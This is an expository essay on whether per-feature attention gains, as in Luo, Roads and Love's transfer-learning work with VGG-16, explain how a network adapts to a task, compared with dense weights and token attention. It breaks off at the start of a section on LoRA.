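# Attention weights as explanations of how neural networks adapt to tasks

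## The claim, and what attention weights are

A neural network that has learned one task can often learn another without starting from scratch. A network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories may already compute responses to fur, metal and wheels, and those responses are useful for finding a dog or a set of car keys. Engineers can therefore adapt the network by strengthening or weakening each response. One way to do this with little computation is to attach a single multiplier, called an *attention weight*, to each response and train only the multipliers. A person can also inspect the multipliers afterwards. If the multiplier on fur has gone up and the multiplier on wheels has gone down, they might conclude that this is what the adaptation changed.

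In *A neuroscience-inspired approach to transfer learning*, a blog post from Bradley Love's group at University College London, Luo, Roads and Love (2020) suggest that their attention mechanism "can potentially be more interpretable than the fully connected weights" of the layer that engineers commonly retrain. Their reason is that each attention weight corresponds to one entire feature map, meaning the responses of one pattern detector across an image. They raise this possibility in the last sentence of the post. Their experiments measured how well the adapted networks recognise objects, and they do not report interpreting the weights and checking that interpretation against what the network does.

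Luo, Roads and Love (2021) made a firmer claim about a different rival model in *The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the journal article behind the post. They called their attention layer more interpretable than another group's generative model, again because each weight corresponds to an entire feature map, and again they did not test the claim.

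### What adaptation changes

A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer combines the previous layer's outputs using weights set by training, then passes on the results. Any quantity the network computes and passes on this way is a *feature*. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, features come from *filters*. A filter is a pattern detector that the network applies at every position of the image, and its responses across the image form its *feature map*. Elsewhere, a feature may be the output of a single neuron.

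*Dense weights*, which the blog post calls fully connected weights, belong to a layer in which every output depends on every input feature, with a separate weight for each pair. The final layer of the network that Luo and colleagues used connects 4,096 features to 1,000 categories, so it has 4,096,000 weights.

*Task adaptation* means changing a trained network, or how it uses its features, so that it does a particular task better. *Fine-tuning* continues training on the new task, updating the network's own weights or small additions to them. Engineers often *freeze* part of the network, keeping those weights fixed while the rest train. Luo and colleagues used the standard method as their baseline, which freezes everything except the final dense layer. Their own method freezes the whole network (VGG-16, an image classifier), inserts 512 multipliers partway through and trains only those.

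Each weight in a dense layer also belongs to exactly one input feature, so that can't be the only advantage of attention weights. A feature that enters the final dense layer has 1,000 weights there, one for each category, and retraining may raise some and lower others. A filter in front of the attention layer has a single multiplier, which retraining raises, lowers or leaves unchanged. This makes the multiplier easier to look up. Whether it is easier to understand depends on what the filter responds to and how much it affects the network's answers, and the argument in the blog post covers neither.

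### Gains and token attention weights

Researchers use the word "attention" for two mechanisms, and evidence about one does not automatically hold for the other. The multipliers described so far are *gains*: each one multiplies one feature, and once training on the task has set it, it stays the same for every input. Written out, with x for the features and g for the gains,

x* = x ⊙ g

where ⊙ means multiplying element by element. Suppose that on some photograph a fur filter responds at 2 and a wheel filter at 3. Gains of 1.5 and 0, learned for finding dogs, turn these into 3 and 0, and the same 1.5 and 0 apply to the next photograph and every one after it. Luo and colleagues start all gains at 1 and forbid negative values, so a gain of 1 leaves a feature as it was, 0 silences it and anything above 1 amplifies it. One gain covers the whole feature map, which means that it cannot favour the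 left half of the picture over the right.

*Token attention weights* come from language processing. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each position. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and defined its attention as

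softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

At every position the network computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V are these vectors stacked into matrices. The network takes the dot product of the query at one position with the key at each position, which is large when the two match well. It then divides by the square root of d, the number of entries in a key. Longer keys tend to give larger products, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that these push the softmax into a range where training slows down. The softmax converts the results into positive weights that sum to 1. The output at that position is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

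In "the cat slept because it was tired", for example, the position of "it" might place 0.7 of its weight on "cat". The network recomputes all the weights for the next sentence. Training fixes the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, but the attention weights exist only while the network is processing a particular text. A transformer layer runs several of these computations in parallel, eight in the original model. Each is an *attention head*, and the full table of weights that one head produces on one input is its *attention pattern*.

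Researchers have also hoped that token attention would help with interpretability. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that, as a side benefit, self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", and they pointed to heads whose behaviour seemed related to sentence structure. Older recurrent networks, which read a text one step at a time, weighted input words in a similar way. Galassi, Lippi and Torroni (2019), in *Attention in Natural Language Processing*, reproduce a single hotel review three times, with the words shaded by attention weight for judgements of location, cleanliness and service. They think such shading can help with partial interpretation but do not consider it a reliable explanation, although it is easy to see why people take it for one.

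Some mechanisms share properties with both gains and token attention weights. Luo and colleagues mention image networks that amplify or suppress whole filters depending on the input image. These multipliers act on features, as gains do, but they depend on the input, as token attention weights do. This dependence is probably the difference that matters most for interpreting an adaptation. A gain is a lasting record of training on the task, while a weight recomputed for each input has to be collected over many inputs before we can learn much about the task from it.

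Most of the published criticism of attention as explanation concerns token attention weights, and much of it goes back to a dispute in 2019. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises the main objection, which is that different attention distributions can produce identical or nearly identical predictions, so a prediction does not show which distribution produced it. To extend this objection to gains, someone would have to find two clearly different sets of gains that give the same outputs in one frozen network on one task. The outputs would have to match across the task's inputs, since a gain cannot change from one input to the next. This seems harder than finding substitute weights for one sentence at a time, but it may still be possible, because later layers mix the features and a rise in one gain could make up for a fall in another.

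Critics of token attention have also erased the tokens with the highest weights and checked whether the decision changed. The equivalent experiment for gains is to silence a feature with a high gain and check whether performance on the task drops. Without such experiments, the research on token attention is good reason to be suspicious of gains as explanations, but it isn't enough to settle whether they explain how a network adapts to a task.

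### Weights on dimensions with known meanings

Luo and colleagues took their mechanism from psychological models of how people sort things into categories, where the weights are much easier to read. In the generalized context model, which Robert Nosofsky published in 1986, people store examples of each category in memory and classify a new object by its similarity to them. Similarity falls with distance, and *REFRESH*, a paper on perceptual similarity, gives the distance that many such models share:

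d(x, y) = (Σᵢ wᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|ʳ)^(1/r)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the positions of two objects on dimension i, wᵢ is the attention weight on that dimension, and the weights sum to 1. The exponent r sets the type of distance; when r = 1, the distance is the sum of the weighted differences.

Luo and colleagues illustrate the effect with kitchen objects that vary in size and in albedo, the share of light that a surface reflects. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a key has an albedo of 0.9 and a size of 0.1, a silver toaster has 0.9 and 0.8, and a salt shaker has 0.2 and 0.1. With weights of 0.5 on each dimension and r = 1, the key is 0.35 from both the toaster and the salt shaker. If the weight on albedo rises to 0.9 and the weight on size falls to 0.1, the albedo dimension stretches and the size dimension shrinks, so the key is now 0.07 from the toaster and 0.63 from the salt shaker. John Kruschke's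 ALCOVE model of 1992 learned such weights from feedback. Each input unit in ALCOVE stands for one psychological dimension and is multiplied by an attention strength, which the model adjusts step by step to reduce its errors. Apart from what the inputs stand for, an attention strength is very close to a gain.

The experimenter knows what the inputs stand for before fitting any weights. In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, Nosofsky used people's confusions between 16 stimuli in a separate task to locate the stimuli on their dimensions. He then predicted performance in four categorisation tasks with the same stimuli, and the predictions were accurate only if attention changed the similarities between stimuli from one category structure to the next.

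Experimenters can work out the best attention weights for a task. In *Selective attention in rat visual category learning*, rats sorted patterns that varied in frequency and orientation. The best strategy was to put a weight of 1 on the dimension that decided the category and 0 on the other, or 0.5 on each when both mattered equally. The weights fitted to the rats' choices followed this pattern. *Focused and distributed*, a study of pigeons, combines the same model with a record of where the birds pecked, which provides a second measure to compare with the weights.

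Luo and colleagues kept the multipliers but replaced the chosen dimensions with 512 unlabelled filters from a network trained on photographs. They write that it "remains an open question" whether the filters correspond to psychological dimensions as researchers understand them. The blog post's claim is thus appealing partly because of earlier models, in which the hardest part of interpreting the weights, knowing what each dimension meant, was already done.

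Later work from Love's group also complicates the link between stretching and explicit attention weights. In *Adaptive stretching of representations across brain regions and deep learning model layers*, Zhang, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues (2025) trained a network on a task in which a cue made either colour or direction of motion relevant. The network represented stimuli that differed in colour as more dissimilar when colour was relevant, and did the same for motion. It learned this stretching through ordinary training, without a dedicated attention mechanism. Since a network can get the same kind of effect without explicit attention weights, any special advantage they have as explanations must lie in how easily people can read them.

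### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two standards for explanations, which researchers often conflate. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction of reoffending together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

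The same gap can exist for gains. If training for dogs raises the gain on a filter that people have labelled "fur", almost everyone will find the explanation convincing, even though the filter might respond to the lawns behind the dogs, or later layers might make little use of it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for this reason that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. They also reject any exemption for models that are supposedly interpretable by design: "Inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise." The blog post's remark about feature maps is such a claim.

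Gains easily meet a weaker standard. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) defends the use of token attention weights where the goal is "architectural faithfulness", on the grounds that they are signals from inside the model with a direct interpretation. Gains also qualify, since the network multiplies each feature by its gain. But a number can be part of the computation and still be weak evidence of what the network relies on.

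Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, and call for grading faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. An explanation based on gains might then be faithful for one network or task and much less so for another. Researchers have not settled how to measure the degree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they still rely on indirect measures, which can lead to different conclusions for different tasks and models.

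These standards raise the question of whether a reading of gains is unique. One assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg find behind existing tests is that models which make the same predictions reason in the same way, so a method that explains two such models differently is unfaithful. If two different sets of gains produced the same behaviour, an explanation based on either set would be in doubt. Another question is whether the gains identify causes, so that the features with high gains are the ones on which performance depends. Erasure tests address this, but they usually assume that each part contributes independently of the others. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse that assumption, and a deep network may well violate it.

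Attention weights also explain little if no one knows what the weighted features mean. This is rarely a problem for token attention weights on the words of a review, because the reader already knows the words. It is an immediate concern for gains. Even a reading of the gains that is unique and identifies real causes would explain very little if it showed only that the network now relies more on filter 212.

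## How to adapt a network by training one weight per feature

Training gains takes little computation because almost everything else in the network stays fixed. Luo and colleagues started with a copy of VGG-16 already trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large public image collection. They froze its 138,357,544 weights and inserted the 512 gains after the fourth of its five convolutional blocks. Every gain starts at 1, so the adapted network produces the same outputs as the original until training begins.

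Next they chose a target class, such as Chihuahua, and trained the gains to favour it. The network still has to choose among all 1,000 categories, but its mistakes on Chihuahuas can count for more than its mistakes on anything else. A setting called α, the "attention intensity", controls how much more. Each training image adds to the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as follows:

loss = α × CE, if the image belongs to the target class

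loss = (1 − α)/(N − 1) × CE, otherwise

CE, or cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct category. It is near 0 for a confident right answer and grows as that probability falls. N is the number of categories. The formula gives the target class a weight of α and divides the remaining 1 − α equally among the other 999 classes. Luo and colleagues used five values of α:

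| α | Their description | Weight on a target image | Weight on any other image | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | No selective attention | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 0.002 | Weak | 0.002 | 0.000999 | about 2 |
| 0.5 | Balanced | 0.5 | 0.0005005 | 999 |
| 0.999 | Strong | 0.999 | 0.000001 | about 998,000 |
| 1 | Complete target focus | 1 | 0 | unlimited |

The lowest value serves as a control because the gains are trained without favoring any class. At 0.5, the target class counts as much as all the others combined. At 1, only pictures of the target count toward the loss, so with Chihuahua as the target, a network that confidently answered "Chihuahua" to every photograph would reach the lowest possible loss.

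Training then adjusts the gains in small steps that reduce the loss. The size and direction of each step depend on the gradient, which for the gain g on one filter is

∂loss/∂g = Σₚ xₚ · ∂loss/∂x*ₚ

Here xₚ is the filter's response at position p in the image, and x*ₚ is that response multiplied by the gain. A gain therefore tends to rise if a stronger response from its filter would have reduced the loss on the training images, whether or not the filter responds to anything a person would associate with the target. If a filter never responds to the training images, the gradient of its gain is 0 and the gain stays at 1. A gain of 1 can therefore mean either that the filter's original strength was about right or that the filter never responded.

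Luo and colleagues trained on 90% of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training images and used the other 10% to decide when to stop. To save computation, each pass through the data included every target image but only a random tenth of the images from each non-target class, which were weighted more heavily to compensate. Training ended when the loss on the held-out images improved by less than 0.1% at two checks in a row.

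### Where to put the gains and which values to allow

The gains could have gone between any two layers of VGG-16. Luo and colleagues chose the middle of the network because brain imaging shows that activity in lateral occipital cortex (LOC), a visual area involved in recognising objects, varies with the number of features people attend to. Lindsay and Miller (2018) provide more direct evidence on depth in *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance*, where they tried gains at each of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers.

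Lindsay and Miller calculated their gains instead of training them. They measured how much more or less strongly each feature map responded to a category than it did on average, which they call its tuning. They multiplied the map by 1 + βf, where f is the tuning value and β sets the overall strength. They also replaced the network's final layer with separate yes-or-no classifiers for 20 categories, which they tested on pairs of photographs laid over each other and on grids of four photographs. Without attention, the classifiers were right 64.4% of the time on the overlaid pairs and 55.6% on the grids, compared with 50% for guessing. Gains at the last convolutional layer raised accuracy by 18.8 and 22.8 percentage points, respectively. Gains at earlier layers generally helped less, and using all the layers at once did no better than using one. The layer in the 2021 study comes after the tenth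 convolutional layer, within the range where Lindsay and Miller found attention most effective.

They also tried setting gains from gradients, which measure how a change in each feature map would affect the classification. In the middle layers, this worked better than setting gains from tuning. The correlation between tuning and gradients was only about 0.2 in early layers and rose to about 0.5 in late ones. Some feature maps that responded strongly to a category had negative gradients for it, so strengthening them made the network less likely to recognise that category. Gains trained as in the 2021 study follow gradients. If training lowers the gain on a filter that responds strongly to dogs, this may help the network to find dogs, and someone who knew only what the filter responds to could not have predicted it.

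The rule against negative gains also comes from neuroscience, where attention changes the strength of a neuron's response but not its sign. FiLM, a 2018 method that Luo and colleagues consider the closest to theirs, allows negative multipliers. A negative gain would be awkward to describe, since later layers would receive a strong response as a strongly negative one. But the rule makes zeros harder to interpret. If training keeps pushing a gain down, it stops at exactly 0, and we can't tell whether the filter was useless for the task or a negative gain would have been better. Luo and colleagues set no upper limit on gains, whereas some earlier methods capped their multipliers at 1 and so could only suppress features.

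Another choice was to use one gain for each feature map. After the fourth block, each map is a 14 by 14 grid, so a gain for every position would have required 100,352 gains instead of 512. A single gain per map assumes that the filter matters equally wherever the target appears. That seems reasonable when a Chihuahua could be anywhere in the photograph, but much less so when the target is always in the same corner.

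Each new target class also requires a new round of training. Luo and colleagues suggest that another network could learn to produce the gains for the current goal. Lekkala and Itti (2020), in *Attentive Feature Reuse for Multi Task Meta learning*, had already built a similar system. Their attention network receives labelled examples of a task, together with the main network's responses to them, and outputs a weight w for each feature map. The system then multiplies each map by 1 − w, so a high attention weight weakens a feature, which is easy to misread. The weights also depend on the examples, so two samples from the same task may produce different weights, and anyone interpreting them would have to separate the effect of the task from that of the sample.

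### What attention improved and what it cost

Luo and colleagues illustrate the effect of gains with a well-known photograph in which many people see nothing recognisable until someone tells them it contains a Dalmatian. VGG-16's top prediction was "shower curtain", with a probability of 5%. With gains trained for Dalmatians, its top prediction was "dalmatian", with 55%. A network that labelled every picture "dalmatian" would also get this one right, so a proper test needs pictures without the target.

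The *hit rate*, H, is the share of target images for which the network answers with the target class. The *false alarm rate*, F, is the share of other images for which it gives the same answer. Signal detection theory combines them into two measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. The *sensitivity*, d′, measures how well the network separates images that contain the target from images that don't. The *criterion*, c, measures how much evidence the network requires to give the target answer, so a network with a lower criterion gives it more readily.

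In an invented example, a network without attention has a hit rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.1, which give a d′ of 2.12 and a criterion of 0.22. If attention raises the rates to 0.9 and 0.2, d′ is still 2.12 but the criterion falls to −0.22. The network detects more Chihuahuas only because it labels more images "Chihuahua". If the hit rate rises to 0.9 but the false alarm rate rises only to 0.12, d′ increases to 2.46, and the network has become better at telling Chihuahuas from everything else.

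Luo and colleagues trained a separate set of gains for each of 200 target classes at each of the five values of α, for a total of 1,000 models. They tested every model on three kinds of images: standard ImageNet photographs not used in training, blends of two photographs at half strength each, and natural adversarial images. The last are unaltered photographs that neural networks tend to get wrong, such as a dragonfly that one network confidently labelled a banana. For blended images, a model scored a hit if it named the target when either photograph showed it. Half of the images in each test contained the target.

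The pattern was the same on all three sets. As α increased, hits and false alarms became more frequent and the criterion fell. Sensitivity rose and then fell, and was highest at α = 0.5. Its lead over sensitivity at the next best α was statistically significant on every set, but was smaller relative to the variation between classes on the harder images (t = 10.2 for standard images, 5.3 for blended ones and 4.4 for adversarial ones). Luo and colleagues had predicted a peak around 0.5, but they tested no values between 0.002 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 0.999, so the true peak could be far from 0.5.

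Lindsay and Miller also found both benefits and bias. When the network had to detect stripes of a given orientation in a given quarter of the image, attention to the orientation lowered the criterion more and raised sensitivity less than attention to the location did. They reason that attention to a feature shifts the representation of every image towards the target, including images that don't contain it. The gains in the 2021 study act on features across the whole image, so they are likely to increase false alarms somewhat.

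The α that best adapts VGG-16 to a task also depends on how one scores the network's answers. In the preprint, Luo and colleagues counted the target as the network's answer whenever it was among the five most probable categories. Sensitivity on adversarial images was then highest at α = 0.999 and significantly lower at 0.5. In the published article, they counted only the most probable category, and the peak was at 0.5. Both versions report identical correlations between the gains, which suggests that the trained models were the same and only the scoring changed.

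### What the gains looked like

As α increased, the gains became more spread out and more of them reached 0. Luo and colleagues also ranked the filters by gain and compared the rankings at neighbouring values of α using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.99 between α = 0.001 and 0.002, 0.62 between 0.002 and 0.5, 0.63 between 0.5 and 0.999, and 0.87 between 0.999 and 1. They concluded that the filters emphasised with increasing attention were "largely consistent".

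The correlation of 0.99 is good evidence that training doesn't set the gains at random, since two almost identical objectives led to almost identical rankings. But every run started with all gains at 1, so we can't tell whether a different starting point would have led to the same result. The correlations of 0.62 and 0.63 seem less impressive because they leave room for a lot of reordering. They also don't determine the correlation between the rankings at α = 0.002 and α = 0.999, which could mathematically be anything from about −0.2 to almost 1. It would therefore be risky to speak of "the Chihuahua filters" without saying which α produced them.

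Some of the reordering may have little to do with recognising Chihuahuas. For example, a filter might respond to another small breed and help the network distinguish it from Chihuahuas. At α = 0.5 this filter is useful, because confusing the other breed with a Chihuahua adds to the loss. At α = 1 that confusion does not add to the loss, and silencing the filter may even reduce the loss by removing evidence for the other breed. Luo and colleagues describe the silenced filters as "not relevant for detecting the target class", but a gain of 0 does not establish this. They could have tested it by silencing those filters in the original network.

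The study also leaves out two comparisons that would have made the gains much more informative. Luo and colleagues expect the features that matter for finding a cat to overlap more with those for a dog than with those for a truck, but they do not report whether similar classes among their 200 received similar gains. They also do not compare the 200 sets of control gains at α = 0.001, which were all trained on in effect the same objective. Differences among these sets would have shown how much gains vary for reasons unrelated to the task. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell how large a difference between the gains for two tasks must be to reflect a difference between the tasks.

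### Gains against a retrained final layer

Luo and colleagues compared their gains with a retrained final layer at α = 0.5, using the same loss, training procedure and tests for both. The gains produced higher sensitivity on all three sets of images, and a lower criterion. This surprised them because they had designed the gains to model human attention and would have been satisfied with nearly matching the standard method.

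The final layer has 8,000 times as many weights as there are gains. For 200 tasks, training only the gains means storing 102,400 numbers instead of about 819 million.

Luo and colleagues suggest that the final layer comes too late to change how the network represents an image, whereas a change halfway through affects every later layer. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because the two methods also differ in the number of trained weights. ImageNet has only about 1,300 training photographs per category, and at α = 0.5 the photographs of one category carry half of the total weight. The final layer, with four million adjustable weights, may have overfitted by learning quirks of those photographs that don't carry over to new ones. Training one gain on each of the 4,096 features that enter the final layer would have helped to separate the two explanations.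 They also did not compare gains with fine-tuning the whole network. Even a clear advantage in sensitivity would be little evidence about which weights are easier to understand, since a method can perform better without being more transparent.

### Putting a price on each feature

The zeros in the 2021 study were a by-product of training on the task. Other methods add a penalty for using each feature, which changes what a zero means.

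An early example is Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, who wanted to stop networks from losing old skills as they learn new ones. They train a mask for each task, with one value per unit (a neuron or a filter):

a = σ(s · e)

Here e is a trained number, σ squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1, and s is a scaling factor. They increase s during each pass through the data so that the mask values end up close to 0 or 1. Unlike Luo and colleagues, they train the network's own weights at the same time. To protect earlier tasks, they block or reduce changes to any weight that connects two units those tasks use. In experiments with sequences of eight image datasets, they report 45 to 80% less forgetting than with existing methods.

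Serrà and colleagues also promote the "monitoring capabilities" of their masks, which make it possible to count how many units a task uses and how many it shares with another task. A large overlap does not necessarily mean that two tasks are similar, because the training favours overlap. It penalises a task for using units, so that some remain free for later tasks, but exempts the units that earlier tasks already use. The overlap therefore depends partly on the penalty and on the order in which the network learned the tasks.

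*AdaHAT* (2026) reports that methods of this kind perform drastically worse once a long sequence of tasks has used up the network's capacity. It therefore allows small changes to the protected weights, which improves performance on long sequences. This probably also makes old masks less reliable as records, because the units an early mask selects may have changed since.

Luo, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinating multiple mental faculties during learning*, penalized the gains themselves. They wanted to model how brain regions work together when people learn new categories from a few pictures. The part of their model that represents the visual system consists of VGG-16 up to the fourth block, 512 gains and a small output layer. They trained this output layer beforehand to identify three features of an insect: thick or thin legs, thick or thin antennae, and a pincer or shovel mouth. A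 second part, the controller, groups the insects into clusters and learns which category each cluster belongs to. It has its own attention weights, one for each of the three features.

After each insect, the controller first adjusts itself to reduce its categorisation errors. The model then adjusts the gains, without direct access to those errors, to reduce

L = λ × (mean squared change in the clusters' activity) + Σᵢ gᵢ

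The first term discourages gains that disrupt the controller, and λ sets its weight. The second is an L1 penalty, which equals the sum of the gains because they can't be negative. Lowering a gain reduces this penalty by a fixed amount per unit, so a gain should stay above 0 only if lowering it further would disturb the clusters enough to raise the first term by more than the penalty falls. A gain of 0 is therefore fairly clear evidence that the controller can work without that filter, given the others that remain. The size of a nonzero gain is less informative, because a filter with strong responses can have the same effect with a smaller gain, and so a smaller penalty.

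In their 2025 study, Luo and colleagues treat the share of zero gains as a measure of how efficiently the visual system is working. They fitted the model to people who had learned three categorisation tasks in a brain scanner. One feature decided the category in the easiest task, two in the next and all three in the hardest. As they predicted, the model had the most zero gains in the easiest task and the fewest in the hardest. The share of zeros fell by 0.044 for each additional relevant feature, or about 22 or 23 of the 512 gains if the share runs from 0 to 1.

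This matches earlier imaging results, in which activity in LOC had more dimensions when more features were relevant. When more features were relevant, classifiers that used LOC activity from the three tasks' scans made fewer errors in telling pairs of insects apart, and the visual part of the model lost less information about the insects. The controller's attention weights and activity in ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region associated with deciding what is relevant to a goal, both became more selective during learning, especially in the tasks with fewer relevant features.

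These comparisons are encouraging for the model but a fairly weak test of the gains. The LOC comparisons rest on a trend across only three tasks, which would probably appear in any model that keeps more information when a task requires more. All the participants also learned the hardest task first, so practice or tiredness could account for some of the difference in the scans. The controller's three weights can be interpreted individually because each belongs to a named feature, but Luo and colleagues interpret the 512 gains only by counting how many are zero, and nothing in the brain data corresponds to an individual gain.

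Luo and colleagues also trained the whole model end to end, adjusting both the gains and the controller to reduce categorisation errors directly. This version was unstable. The controller created more clusters than it needed, the model no longer learned as people do, and its gains didn't show the expected pattern of resource use across tasks. They think the two parts became misaligned because nothing made the visual part preserve the controller's clusters. The gains from 2021 were trained inside a frozen network, where nothing else changed, so this result isn't a reason to distrust them. But it does mean that the number of zeros reflects the training objective as well as the task, since the same layer of gains in the same network tracked task complexity under one objective and not under another.

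## How weights on single features compare with dense weights

When people call one set of weights more transparent than another, they could mean at least four things:

- Training changed only a few numbers, so a person can look at all of them.
- Each number belongs to one identifiable thing.
- Someone can trace how a change in one number affects the network's output.
- A person who sees the numbers can predict the network's behaviour better than a person who doesn't.

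Gains have the obvious advantage of being fewer than dense weights, and each one belongs to a single filter, which is the property that *A neuroscience-inspired approach to transfer learning* cites. It is much less clear that their effects are easier to trace or that they help anyone predict what the network will do.

### What a gain does to dense weights

Gains and dense weights are less different than they look. The layer after the gains multiplies its input features x by a matrix of dense weights, W, so we can fold the gains g into that matrix:

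W(g ⊙ x) = (W·diag(g)) x, which gives W′ = W·diag(g)

Here diag(g) is a square matrix with the gains on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each column of W holds the weights applied to one feature, and multiplying W by diag(g) scales that column by the feature's gain.

In VGG-16, the layer after the gains is a convolution with 512 filters, each applied to 3 by 3 patches of all 512 feature maps. It therefore has 512 × 512 × 9 = 2,359,296 weights, and each gain rescales the 4,608 that apply to its feature map. Raising the gain on a fur filter from 1 to 1.5 multiplies all 4,608 by 1.5, so their proportions stay the same. Retraining the convolution could make the same change, but it could also make one later filter depend more on fur and another depend less on it, which no setting of the gains can do.

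So the gains are compact because they are a restricted kind of dense change. But 512 numbers are still a lot to read, and they describe only what training changed. To work out what the change does, we also need the frozen weights it acts on. A final layer can also be sparse. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong et al., 2021) fitted final layers with few nonzero weights to make deep networks easier to debug.

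We can also fold the gains into the layer before them. Each filter in VGG-16 passes on max(0, u), where u is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant called the bias. For any gain that isn't negative,

g · max(0, u) = max(0, g · u)

A gain of 1.5 therefore has the same effect as multiplying the filter's own weights and bias by 1.5. The pooling step at the end of the fourth block, which keeps the largest response in each small patch, doesn't change this, because the largest response is still the largest after scaling. The equation fails for negative gains. With g = −1 and u = 2, the left side is −2 and the right side is 0.

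A gain's value is meaningful only relative to frozen filters. If training could also change the filters, it could double a filter's weights and halve its gain, and the network would behave as before. Someone who saw the gain fall from 1 to 0.5 might conclude that the filter had become less important, even though its effect was the same. (A gain of exactly 0 is an exception, because no rescaling of the filter can compensate for it.) Luo and colleagues avoid the problem by freezing everything except the gains.

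Once the network is frozen, gains have an advantage that the blog post doesn't mention, which is that their effect doesn't depend on how each filter's weights are scaled. Suppose that, before any adaptation, we doubled one filter's weights and bias and halved all the weights that read from it. The original and rescaled versions of VGG-16 would compute the same function with different dense weights, but a gain of 1.5 on that filter would have the same effect in both. Because a gain is a ratio, we can't calculate the size of the change in the filter's output without knowing its original output.

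Weights in the final layer are also tied to single features, so a gain's link to a single feature map is a smaller advantage than it seems. Each class has one weight for each of the 4,096 preceding features. A weight that connects feature 87 to "Chihuahua" arguably has a more specific meaning than a gain on filter 212, because the class has a name, while the gain affects 512 later filters that nobody has named.

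The softmax computes class probabilities only from the differences between class scores, so adding the same amount to feature 87's final-layer weights for all 1,000 classes doesn't change the probabilities. We can therefore interpret a rise in its weight for Chihuahuas only by comparing it with the changes in its weights for the other classes.

### From a weight to the output

Final-layer weights are easier to trace because each acts directly on a class score. A feature's contribution to the score is its activation times its weight, and the contributions simply add up. A small example with invented numbers shows how gains would work in this position. Suppose that a score depends on two features, each with a readout weight that connects it to the score:

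| Feature | Activation | Readout weight | Gain | Contribution before | Contribution after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The gains raise the score from 2.1 to 2.7. Anyone who looked only at the gains would probably say that feature B had driven the change, but the gain of 3 adds half as much to the score as the gain of 1.2. The effect of each gain is

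change in score = w · x · (g − 1)

where w is the readout weight and x is the activation. The size of a gain is therefore not the size of its effect. The effect also depends on the image. If the two activations swapped places, the gain of 1.2 would add 0.01 and the gain of 3 would add 8.

Dense weights can mislead in the same way. These gains are equivalent to changing the readout weights from 0.5 and 1 to 0.6 and 3. The larger change still has the smaller effect on the first image, but in a final layer we can correct for this with one multiplication per feature.

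That correction doesn't work for gains halfway through VGG-16, where three more convolutional layers and three fully connected layers come between the gains and the probabilities. Suppose the total in the example is the input to another unit, which passes on only the amount above 2.5. Without gains, the total is 2.1 and the unit passes on 0. With only the gain on feature A, the total is 2.5, and with only the gain on feature B it is 2.3, so the unit still passes on 0. With both gains, the total is 2.7 and the unit passes on 0.2, an effect that testing the gains one at a time would miss.

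Researchers can still measure a gain's effect by setting it back to 1 and running the network again. This method is sound, but it works just as well for dense weights, and most of the information comes from running the network rather than from reading the gain. The blog post attributes the gains' performance to "cascading effects through subsequent network layers", which also make it harder to say what any one gain did.

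### What the VGG-16 comparison leaves open

The 2021 study changed both the position and the form of the trained weights. To tell which mattered, Luo and colleagues would have needed all four combinations:

| Position | One gain per feature | Dense weights |
|---|---|---|
| After the fourth block | 512 gains (tested) | 2,359,296 weights of the next convolution (not tested) |
| At the final layer | 4,096 gains (not tested) | 4,096,000 weights (tested) |

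If both gains and dense weights did better after the fourth block, depth would be the likely explanation. If gains did better than dense weights in both positions, overfitting would be more likely, since dense weights in the same position can reproduce anything the gains do.

The comparison also lacks some less obvious controls. Luo and colleagues trained both methods with the same settings, including a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.0003. It would have been better to tune each method separately, because a setting that suits 512 gains may not suit four million dense weights. A final layer with only a few hundred trainable weights would have shown whether the number of weights mattered more than their form. The final layer should also start from its original weights, because the gains start at 1, which leaves a working network unchanged.

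Interpretability needs a separate measure, such as how well readers can predict the adapted network's behavior from each set of weights, because none of these controls would address it.

### Reading dense changes in language models

Since 2021, researchers have made some progress in reading dense changes, mostly in language models. Engineers often fine-tune these models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin trained matrices:

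W′ = W + (α/r)·BA

A has r rows and B has r columns, where r, called the rank, is usually small. The number α sets the strength of the change. The product BA has the same shape as W, so LoRA can alter every weight in W while training far fewer numbers.

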